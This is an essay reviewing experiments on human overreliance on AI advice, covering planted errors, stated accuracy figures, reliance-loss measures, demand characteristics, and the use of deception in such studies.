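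Some evidence suggests that people check AI advice when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found less overreliance when the AI's explanation was a highlight than when it was written out and took more effort to follow. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments in which an AI explained its advice. In five of them the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it happened even without the explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the general claim that an explanation must allow checking to be useful. An explanation could also help by showing that the AI relied on something that tends to accompany its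 mistakes, which would be a reason to trust it less even if nobody could confirm the answer.

### Advice that was nearly always wrong

Researchers might be able to rule out sensible trust by giving people advice that is almost never right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro did this with six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and the study measured how often they did.

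In two studies, having an AI available made people much less likely to say "I don't know". In Study 1a, 314 people either worked alone or could put each question to the language model Step 3.5 Flash. Those working alone said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. Among 310 new participants, those without the AI said "I don't know" to 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with it.

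The researchers argue that this was not sensible delegation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Following good advice is sensible. If the AI had been reliable, people might have stopped saying "I don't know" simply because they now had a good source.
2. On these questions the AI was nearly always wrong.
3. Relying on a tool that is nearly always wrong is not sensible delegation.
4. The fall in "I don't know" answers therefore reveals a tendency to defer to AI output.

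The AI was nearly always wrong. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green, is acceptable under the researchers' own answer key. But the tool's record alone does not show that participants judged badly. Relying on such a tool is a mistake by the outcome standard, but by the knowledge standard it is a mistake only if participants had reason to doubt the tool.

Most participants had little reason to doubt the AI's advice. The study never showed them the model's name. Anyone who asked about the figurehead on the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix* saw one answer, either a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, and couldn't know that the model had given all three. Participants presumably judged the AI by their experience of other chatbots, which would have given them reason to trust it. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the study's six questions to three leading assistants, the assistants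 were often right on five, though all three failed on the hardest, about the car a character drives. A few participants may have had better grounds for doubt. One stored answer about *The Grand Budapest Hotel* gave Agatha a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but anyone who remembered the film well would know that the mark is on her face and shaped like Mexico.

Participants also didn't need much confidence in the AI to reasonably follow it. In the researchers' later experiments, unpaid participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, so an average participant would have reason to prefer the AI's answer if she expected it to be right more than about a quarter of the time. On a question where she had no idea, any chance that the AI was right was reason enough to follow it, because a wrong answer in Studies 1a and 1b left her no worse off than declining to answer.

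The researchers' best reply is that the AI did more than fill gaps in what participants knew. In the later experiments, unpaid participants with AI advice got only 9.2% of the questions right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. This is good evidence of harm. But the person in the table who always follows the AI also gives up seven right answers, for good reason. To show that participants were unreasonable, the researchers would need to know how sure participants were of the answers they gave up, and they didn't record those answers before showing the advice.

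When mistakes cost money, participants asked the AI less often and got more questions right, although its advice was no better. This suggests that some of them had doubts they could act on. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. If they did, the advice being wrong would not explain the fall.

### A stated accuracy of 85%

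In some experiments, the researchers give participants a definite reason to trust the AI. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as past failures and hours of study. The workers first did 15 training cases and saw the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked training cases on which it was that accurate.

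The AI was 66.5% accurate on the set the test cases came from. The researchers reversed eight correct predictions among the 36 test cases, which lowered the accuracy of the advice workers saw to 58.3%. They measured anchoring bias, which they describe as being irrationally anchored to the AI's decision, by how often workers agreed with the AI.

Rastogi and colleagues openly say they overstated the AI's accuracy to induce the bias. They defend the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic, because a system can do well on the data its developers used and worse on later cases, leaving its users' trust misplaced.

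In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) replies that the workers had been told the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it perform at that level, so expecting it to continue was reasonable. Using information can worsen a person's decision without that person being biased. The formula above supports him. In a second experiment on the same task, people working alone were right 61.9% of the time. A worker with that accuracy who believed the 85% figure would expect the AI to be right in about 78% of their disagreements. At the actual accuracy of the advice she saw, the AI would be right in about 46% of them. Both figures assume independent errors. Almost all of her apparent overreliance could come from believing what the researchers told her.

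AI systems can get worse after their developers have tested them, and people who trust an outdated accuracy figure will make more mistakes. An experiment that gives participants an accuracy figure and then plants more errors than the figure implies models this danger fairly. But outside the experiment, the fault would lie with whoever supplied the figure and failed to update it, so the results are weak evidence that people are irrational about AI.

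The results on the reversed predictions are also less bleak than the label suggests. Workers disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25, while disagreement on the other test cases stayed near 10%. Many workers therefore noticed something wrong despite the accuracy they had been promised, and more did when they had longer to look. Collins suspects the 10% figure is an error, since he finds it unbelievably low, and notes that the effect of time barely reaches statistical significance.

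The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that was right 60% of the time. The groups with AI advice did worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong and better when it was right, so their overall scores, between 61.0% and 61.9%, were about the same as those of people working alone. Collins observes that whatever made people follow wrong advice less also made them follow right advice less. A partial exception was the group that saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low and had more time when it was low. On low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, this group got 43.8% right, compared with 36 to 38% in the other groups with AI advice, and it did about as well as those groups on the remaining cases. Telling people when to doubt the AI seems more promising than making them doubt it in general.

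### Hiding and disclosing an AI's quality

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) directly tested what happens when people learn how accurate their adviser is. Their 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Only half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

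| AI's accuracy on the five transcripts | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed. People who didn't know their adviser's accuracy switched about equally often whichever adviser they had, as expected, since they had no way to tell the advisers apart. Those with the worst adviser ended up five percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own. When the accuracy was disclosed, people with that adviser switched less and the loss disappeared.

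When asked, participants typically expected the AI to be right on three of the five transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the undue reliance on the worse advisers to the gap between this expectation and the AI's performance. But the expectation was about right for the AI's overall record, since it was a version of GPT-4 that had been right on 56% of all 132 transcripts in the collection. Participants were wrong only about the small sets that the researchers had selected for the AI's failures.

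People still switched on 14% of transcripts after learning that their adviser was right only 20% of the time, although a blind guess among three contestants is right 33% of the time. This may have been reasonable, because they knew that exactly one of the adviser's five guesses was correct. A participant who switched once, hoping to have picked the correct guess, would have switched on 20% of the transcripts.

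The clearer mistake was following the AI too little. Participants with the best adviser were right on about 37% of the transcripts alone and could have reached 60% by always following it. They reached 46% when they knew its accuracy and 48% when they didn't. They apparently overestimated their own accuracy, since their average confidence in their guesses was about 60%. Someone who thinks she is as accurate as the AI has no reason to prefer its answer. An experiment that planted only wrong advice would not have revealed this mistake, and researchers might have taken the participants' reluctance to follow the AI for good judgement.

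### Whom to trust, and when

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to put a separate cost on following the AI too often or too rarely and on following it in the wrong cases. They look at how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, and compare her score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
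- The benchmark is the best expected score for someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks between them.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for such a person if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the participant's real score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by failing to tell good advice from bad. The framework divides both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that combining the two answers could add.

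In the earlier example, a person knows 40 answers and guesses on 60, and the AI is right 90% of the time. The baseline is 90 right answers. The benchmark is 94, which she reaches by following the AI in the 30 of 34 disagreements where she is guessing. If she follows it in all 34, she gets 90, and the four lost answers are all reliance loss. If she follows it in 30 but gives up the four answers she knew and keeps four guesses, she gets about 87, and the loss of about seven answers is all discrimination loss. Her reliance in that case is at the ideal level, so advice to trust the AI less would not help her.

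Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyze an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that the AI's explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following its advice on the wrong questions.

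They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance in nearly every condition, and even perfect use of their own judgement would have added little. A participant who rejected wrong advice more often would probably have rejected a good deal of right advice too.

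In the more recent used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions when they saw only the AI's overall verdict, and in 66.9% when they saw the most detailed advice. Mishra and colleagues found that the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they told right advice from wrong. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who always followed it would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

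The framework treats every decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit tasks where a person can settle on something in between. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. The main analyses fit the benchmark to the same data they evaluate, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do. However, Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports their conclusions.

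Planted errors create a further difficulty because the ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right in the experiment, including those errors. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the ideal decision-maker would use the AI's actual accuracy of 58.3%, while participants had only the 85% figure and what they saw in training. A participant who made perfect use of that information could still show a large reliance loss. To judge whether a participant was unreasonable, researchers would have to recalculate the benchmark from what that participant had been told and shown. It would also help to ask participants how accurate they think they and the AI are, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did.

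## Participants' guesses about the purpose of the study

Asking people how accurate they think an AI is can change how they treat its advice. So can any other cue to what the researchers hope to find. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the sum of such cues an experiment's demand characteristics. These cues include rumours about the research, the recruitment notice, the instructions and the procedure itself.

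Orne noticed how much people will do once they have agreed to take part in an experiment. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked why, whereas those who had first agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked where. In another trial, participants received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet requiring 224 additions. They generally kept adding for several hours, even when instructions on a card were to tear up every sheet they finished, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group. Orne concluded that participants want to be a "good subject" and try to work out what a study is for so that they can help it succeed.

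Participants who guess a study's purpose bias its results only if the guess changes their answers. Those who don't care about the hypothesis will answer as they would have anyway. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes between the beliefs participants form from cues about the purpose and the effect of those beliefs on the results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, describes a framework in which, for such an effect to occur, participants must be aware of the hypothesis, want to comply with it and have a strategy for doing so. With AI advice, the strategy is easy because participants only have to agree or disagree with the AI.

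### Two guesses with opposite effects

Participants who see a chatbot beside every question can easily guess that the study is about chatbot use. To be helpful, they may open it and take its answer when they would otherwise have trusted their memory. In the second film-question study by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with no money at stake asked the AI about an average of 5.44 of the six questions. The questions were hard enough to explain much of that, but some participants may have felt they were expected to press the button. Study 4 showed the advice automatically, and "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1%, so eagerness to press the button can't fully explain participants' reliance on the AI.

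Another participant may reason that nobody would run an experiment just to see whether people accept good advice, conclude that some of the advice must be wrong, and start looking for errors. Orne also observed that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects tend to lean the other way in an effort to be honest. Someone who realises that the researchers expect her to be gullible may resist advice she would normally follow.

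The effects of these guesses show up in two rates. The figures below are invented, but the directions follow from the behaviour.

| What the participant does | Share of wrong advice she follows (deference rate) | Share of correct advice she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no guess | 50% | 20% |
| Thinks the study is about using AI and goes along with it | 70% | 10% |
| Expects planted errors and distrusts all the advice | 30% | 40% |
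| Expects planted errors and can check the advice | 30% | 15% |

Participants who go along with the AI have a higher deference rate and reject correct advice less often, while general distrust has the opposite effects. Participants who look for errors and can check the advice, as Skitka's students could with their gauges, have a lower deference rate without rejecting more correct advice. Their results then look like good judgement, although they might never check so carefully at work.

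Averages can hide the effects of participants' guesses. If half of the participants went along with the AI and half distrusted it, the two rates would average 50% and 25%, almost the same as if nobody had guessed anything. The only sign would be unusually large differences between participants. When nearly all the advice is wrong, as with the film questions, researchers have too little correct advice to calculate the second rate. Even with both rates, they can't distinguish a participant who suspects planted errors from one who already disliked AI unless they vary the cues.

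Comparisons between groups are less vulnerable than single rates. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break down the difference between two groups in any experiment as follows:

Measured difference = true difference + effect of the guess in group 1 − effect of the guess in group 2

If both groups make the same guess and act on it equally, its effects cancel when the groups are compared. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because what the experimenter varies may itself prompt the guess. The training that led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong directives may have taught them to be careful, but it also gave them a clue that the experiment would contain errors. A single deference rate, such as the 79.8% from Shaw and Nave's first study, isn't compared with a second group's, so any effect of participants' guesses remains in it.

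People also feel some pressure outside experiments to do what an authority figure seems to want. An employer who installs an AI tool, for example, usually wants staff to use it. De Quidt and colleagues note that when the experimenter stands in for a real authority figure, participants' response to what the experimenter seems to want may be part of what the study should measure. The experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) uses this pressure deliberately. An experimenter hosts a call, and participants can tell that their choices to follow the AI are on record, much as workers know that others will judge how they use it.

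### Questions that change behaviour

Researchers can also influence participants through what they ask them to report. In the film-question studies, when Marcoccia and colleagues added a confidence rating after each question, participants without AI answered "I don't know" much less often. The figures below are for participants with no money at stake.

| Study | Confidence ratings | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
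|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | Yes | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |

Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged people to guess. This is plausible, because someone who can rate her confidence at 5 out of 100 can admit that she doesn't know while still answering. The accuracy figures are also consistent with guessing. People without AI got 28% of the questions right in both Study 2 and Study 3, although they attempted many more in Study 2, so the extra answers were apparently almost all wrong. The ratings may also have made the AI's effect look smaller, since the gap between people with and without AI was 16 percentage points in Study 2 and between 30 and 41 points in the other studies.

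A comparison across studies can't prove that the ratings were responsible, because each study had a different sample and researchers didn't randomly assign people to studies. Studies 1a and 1b gave people without AI the same task and still differed by eight points, perhaps because the researchers limited recruitment to the United States from Study 1b onwards. The fall to 17% is much larger, which makes the ratings the most likely explanation. Study 3 also introduced reminders about money, but only for participants with money at stake, so the reminders can't explain the rise back to 32%. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants in one study for ratings.

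Trust questionnaires may have a similar effect, since participants who have just told researchers that they trust an AI may feel they ought to follow it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants rated their trust after every interaction, and these ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often they switched to the AI's answer in the next one. A wish to be consistent may explain part of this correlation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), researchers waited until after all 160 rounds to ask how accurate the AI had been. Asking this late keeps the question from affecting how participants do the task, but their answers are then influenced by having done it.

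In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students at the University of Osaka estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and then estimated again. Students in 2023 and 2024 reported after the task whether they thought AI or humans would be better at it, while new students in 2025 answered this question before the task. Stated beliefs did not differ detectably between the two groups advised by ChatGPT (45 and 42 students), but the average weight of advice was 0.592 in the earlier group and 0.505 in the later one.

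The early question may have made students warier of ChatGPT, but the early and late questionnaires were used in different years, and students in the later year used ChatGPT much more often in daily life. Fu and Hanaki acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. When the advice came from other students, the weight of advice was 0.326 with the late questionnaire and 0.322 with the early one, even though stated beliefs differed between those groups, so there is no sign that asking early generally reduces reliance. The ChatGPT advice was the model's ordinary output, so the study doesn't show how a questionnaire affects deference to planted errors.

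Requiring participants to answer before they see the advice reveals much about a study's purpose. Orne remarked that even the dullest student who takes a test twice, with some treatment in between, knows that the researchers expect a change. When Fu and Hanaki's students gave their second estimate, a slider showed their first estimate and the advice in different colours. Some students may have moved towards the advice to please the researchers, and others may have kept their first estimate to look consistent. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this concern for survey experiments. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with relatively experienced respondents.

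### Finding out what people suspected

The obvious remedy is to ask participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was for. Orne recommended starting with an open question, pressing anyone who said "I don't know" to guess, and asking about specific hypotheses only much later. He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which neither side pushes very hard because participants know that admitting too much may disqualify them and experimenters don't want to lose their data. People may also work out the hypothesis from their own behaviour. Someone who has just changed five answers to match a chatbot may conclude that the study was about changing answers, even though this idea played no part in her choices.

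*Can Humans Detect AI?* proposes removing participants who correctly guess the purpose of the study. This is a problem when the errors are planted, because participants who spot them are the most likely to realise that the study is about errors. Excluding these participants leaves a higher proportion of people who were taken in, which raises the deference rate for a reason unrelated to demand characteristics.

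Orne's alternative was to describe the whole procedure to people who don't take part, show them the materials, and ask what they think the researcher wants to prove and how they would have responded. These people can't infer the purpose from their own behaviour, because they haven't done the experiment. If their answers match those of the real participants, the cues alone may explain the result. This would be easy to do in studies of AI advice. Researchers could show people the puzzles, the chatbot and the instructions, and ask how often a participant is supposed to follow the chatbot's advice. But a match would be weak evidence that the cues caused the result, since people may be good at predicting what others do.

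Researchers can also keep the cues and remove the treatment. Orne's laboratory did this with sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. Participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with a sandwich and ice water. Some had first signed an alarming release form and had a red "panic button" within reach. The ten controls had no button and knew they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, but only six differences passed a lenient test of significance.

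### Signalling the hypothesis on purpose

de Quidt and colleagues proposed measuring how strongly people respond to a cue by giving them an unmistakable one. One group reads that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and another group reads that they expect less. If these signals are stronger than any cue already in the experiment, the behaviour of people who had made no guess should lie somewhere between the two groups.

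"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, covering 11 standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected higher choices, such as giving more money, and told another group that they expected lower ones. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When participants were instead told that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing higher or lower, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations. For a single decision in which half of the participants follow wrong advice, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these figures would correspond to gaps of about 6.5 and 30 points in the share who follow the advice. Whether people are equally sensitive when they respond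 to AI advice is unknown.

The method assumes that people don't deliberately do the opposite of what researchers want. This seems safe enough in the tasks where de Quidt and colleagues checked it. They classed 180 of 266 people as complying with a signal to give more money and seven as defying it. In an investment task, they classed 146 of 247 as complying and 16 as defying. The method also fails if participants have learned to second-guess researchers' statements, which is a real risk in studies that involve deception.

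The method is also harder to apply to AI advice, because it requires that a signal change only what people think the researchers want. Telling a participant that the researchers expect her to give away less money doesn't change what the money is worth. But if she is told that they expect her to follow the AI less, she may reasonably infer that its advice is poor. Her deference rate would then fall because her opinion of the AI had changed, and the range would be too wide. Researchers might reduce this problem by giving a reason for their expectation that is unrelated to accuracy, for example that people like to solve puzzles for themselves.

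### How far the reassuring evidence carries over

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, also told some participants the hypothesis beforehand and found little effect. They repeated well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. Of the participants who were told nothing, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling people the hypothesis raised this share but did not change the experiments' results. Even a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis changed the results of only some experiments and had no effect on average.

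Many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it, which Mummolo and Peterson put down to inattention. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggests that inattention might fully explain their result. But when Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) sent strong and opposite signals to the two sides of four classic comparisons in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, they could not eliminate or reverse any of the effects, either in the laboratory or online. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same for explicit cues given to 2,254 people. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

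These findings carry over only partly to deference rates. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between groups. Their test would have missed a shift that affected everyone's answers equally, and such a shift would distort a deference rate. Participants in their surveys also saw only one version of the materials, so even those who wanted to help had to work out which answer would support the hypothesis. That is much easier for participants who can see an AI's answer. Mummolo and Peterson also count the absence of an experimenter as one of the protections of online surveys, and a laboratory experiment may lack that protection.

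On this evidence, demand characteristics probably don't explain most of a deference rate as high as 80%, or the near-disappearance of "I don't know" answers in the film studies. They could more easily explain a gap of a few points between people who were warned about AI errors and people who weren't.

No published experiment on AI advice appears to have deliberately signalled its hypothesis and measured the change in deference. The nearest is an indirect check in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. The instructions praised this selectiveness and described the advice the AI did give as valuable, which might have pushed participants to accept it. But before the AI first declined, participants with high perceived expertise accepted its advice about as often as a control group without those instructions.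 The difference was 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.784), so the study could have missed a modest effect. A second result is more persuasive. After the AI had declined to advise them, participants with low perceived expertise accepted its advice less often, although they had read the same praise. Instructions that made everyone more willing to accept advice could not have produced this result.

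## Trust in the experimenter and the use of deception

Participants may go along with a researcher because they assume the researcher has a good reason for showing them something, even if they haven't guessed what the study is about and don't want to please anyone. Paul Grice (1975) argued that conversation depends on cooperation, so listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the occasion requires, to say only what they believe, and to be relevant and clear. Bless, Strack and Schwarz (1992) argue in *The informative functions of research procedures* that participants bring the same expectations to experiments. Participants may rely on these expectations more than usual because researchers give everyone identical instructions and rarely explain them.

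On this account, Orne's participants added up random digits for hours because their only alternative was to leave, which led them to look for a purpose in the task. Bless and colleagues think the result would have been very different if participants could have moved on to other tasks. Similarly, a participant given a hard question, two buttons and an AI's answer may conclude that the task is to use the answer.

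The argument about AI advice then runs as follows:

1. People assume that what an experimenter shows them is relevant and offered in good faith.
2. In an experiment on AI advice, a university has supplied the AI and put its answers on the screen.
3. Participants therefore give those answers more weight than they would give the same answers from an AI that nobody had vouched for.
4. So the deference rate includes some deference to the university.

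### How well the argument holds

There is good evidence that people treat what a researcher gives them as meaningful. In one study that Bless and colleagues describe, German students gave their opinion of a fictitious "educational contribution". Those who had just estimated how much the Swedish government pays its students were more favourable (4.7 on an eight-point scale) than those who had just estimated American tuition fees (2.8). Both groups had apparently used the earlier question to work out what the researchers meant.

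When people estimate whether someone is an engineer or a lawyer, they tend to rely on a personality sketch and neglect how many engineers and lawyers are in the group. In the first experiment in *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1991), 44 German students relied on the sketch more if they believed that a psychologist had written it than if they believed that a computer had drawn the details at random. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that experiments exaggerate how common such errors are, because researchers present irrelevant information as though it mattered. Experiments that plant faulty AI advice may exaggerate overreliance in the same way, by presenting the advice as though it were help.

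Relevant information can still be wrong, and a researcher can cancel any implied guarantee of accuracy by warning participants. Trust in the researcher can hardly explain why Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directives after she warned them that it could fail.

The second premise is also doubtful in some experiments, because participants may not think of the university as the source of the advice. Participants who opened the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study probably judged it by the chatbots they already used. The university's backing should matter more for an unfamiliar system, such as the new product that Dratsch and colleagues described to their radiologists. It should matter most when researchers state an accuracy figure, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

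To measure how much their own backing adds to the weight people give AI advice, researchers would have to vary that backing while keeping the advice the same. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did something close to this when they asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed the figure to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to earlier participants. Everyone got the figure from the same researchers, so trust in them probably doesn't explain the difference, but it could explain part of the 0.30 that the groups have in common. In a direct test, researchers would tell some participants that the university had built and checked the AI, and others that the research team had found it online and knew nothing about it.

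Even if a university's backing turned out to raise deference a lot, researchers shouldn't automatically subtract its effect, because employers also vouch for the AI tools they install. A radiologist whose hospital has bought a system can reasonably assume that someone checked it, so an experiment without any such assurance would be less like her job. But an employer normally wants the tool to be right, whereas the researcher has made sure that it is sometimes wrong. Staff also have chances to correct misplaced trust, because unlike participants they can ask colleagues about a tool and learn over months where it fails. Staff who think management bought the tool to cut jobs, however, may trust it less than participants trust a tool backed by a university. No employer or university has vouched for the public chatbots people use at home, so a deference rate measured in a university study could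 be too high for those users.

Researchers could try to remove the assumption of good faith by warning participants that some material will be misleading. Bless and colleagues expect that people would then also use relevant information less, including, in a study of AI advice, the correct advice.

### Doubting that the AI is real

The opposite risk is that participants don't believe what the researchers tell them about the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and suggested replacements. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates,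 which was harmless. The researchers say they simulated the AI to control the type and frequency of its errors.

On meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Those who saw the advice immediately chose the AI's wrong ingredient on 64% of these meals, compared with 48% for participants who had to decide first, request the advice or wait for it.

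Participants who had to wait saw a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, although no AI was doing so. The suggested replacements had a real basis, since the researchers had calculated them from a database of flavour molecules and carbohydrate content. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the AI's suggestions, but the study's listed measures include no question about whether participants believed that an AI had produced them.

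Disbelief could push the results in either direction. Participants who think the researchers wrote the advice may suspect a trap and reject it, or they may assume the researchers know the right answers and follow it. Knowing how many participants doubted that the advice came from an AI would at least limit the possible error. Among those who saw the advice straight away, if 20% had doubted this, the deference rate among the believers would have been between 55% (if every doubter always followed the wrong advice) and 80% (if none ever did). If only 5% had doubted it, the range would be 62% to 67%. One question at the end of the study would give a rough estimate of the share of doubters.

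Logg and colleagues avoided deception by using a description that was literally true. The advice, 163 pounds, was the average of 415 earlier estimates, and the "algorithm" was the calculation of that average. The advice was not a planted error, since the man weighed 164 pounds, but the label left participants to imagine what kind of algorithm had produced it. In another of their experiments, participants read that an algorithm had estimated how attractive a fictional character would find someone. The estimate was the average guess of 48 people. Participants again gave it more weight when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm (0.38 compared with 0.26).

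Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, is not convinced that this avoids deception, because he would have expected something more sophisticated than an average. Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm is, and 42% of the 226 definitions referred to mathematics, equations or calculation. They take this as evidence that participants understood the term. But a person can define an algorithm correctly and still imagine that this one had analysed the photograph or the description of the character. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they thought this algorithm had done.

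Collins argues that findings from simulated AI apply to real AI only if participants believed the simulation was real and a real system would have behaved the same way, and that researchers rarely test either assumption. The risk of disbelief probably varies with the task. In 2026, participants can easily believe that an AI wrote a fluent chatbot reply, but they may suspect that an error such as missing the rice on a plate was staged.

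### When believers and doubters behave differently

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant judged the length of lines after a group of the experimenter's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. This is similar to planting errors in AI advice, and participants who suspect the trick have a reason to ignore the group. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with the rest. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies, usually by a medium to large amount, and the other four found no significant difference.

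Most of these studies measured suspicion by asking participants afterwards whether they had been suspicious, and those who had resisted the group may have been more willing to claim that they had seen through the deception. Experiments that make participants suspicious beforehand avoid this problem. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight such experiments, with mixed results. Specific tip-offs tended to change behaviour, while a general statement that deception might occur usually did not. Jones and colleagues disclosed in their consent form that their study required some deception, but such a general notice may have made little difference.

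In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants who doubted the cover story tended to obey more. Milgram ordered participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 26 participants continued to the highest shock and 14 broke off. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of what participants had believed. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse to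 go on.

Milgram's participants filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, when those who had obeyed had a motive to report that they hadn't believed in the shocks. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, also reject the broader claim that participants generally saw through the deception, which they think fits neither the participants' behaviour nor their own accounts. But even a minority of doubters could have raised the obedience rate.

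Participants in a study of AI advice can doubt the advice, the stakes, or both. If they suspect that the advice is a trick, they have less reason to follow it, as in Asch's experiments. If they think the advice is genuine but know that the patient on the screen doesn't exist, they have less reason to check it, as with Milgram's fake shocks. A single question about whether the study seemed realistic would not distinguish between these doubts.

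### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists follow an informal ban on lying to participants. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015), which is critical of the ban, reports that journals almost never publish papers that break it. Economists defend the ban by treating participants' trust as a resource that all researchers share. A researcher who lies gets a more convenient experiment but may leave participants suspicious, which harms everyone who later recruits them. Hertwig and Ortmann add that psychologists leave the decision to deceive largely to the researcher who benefits from it.

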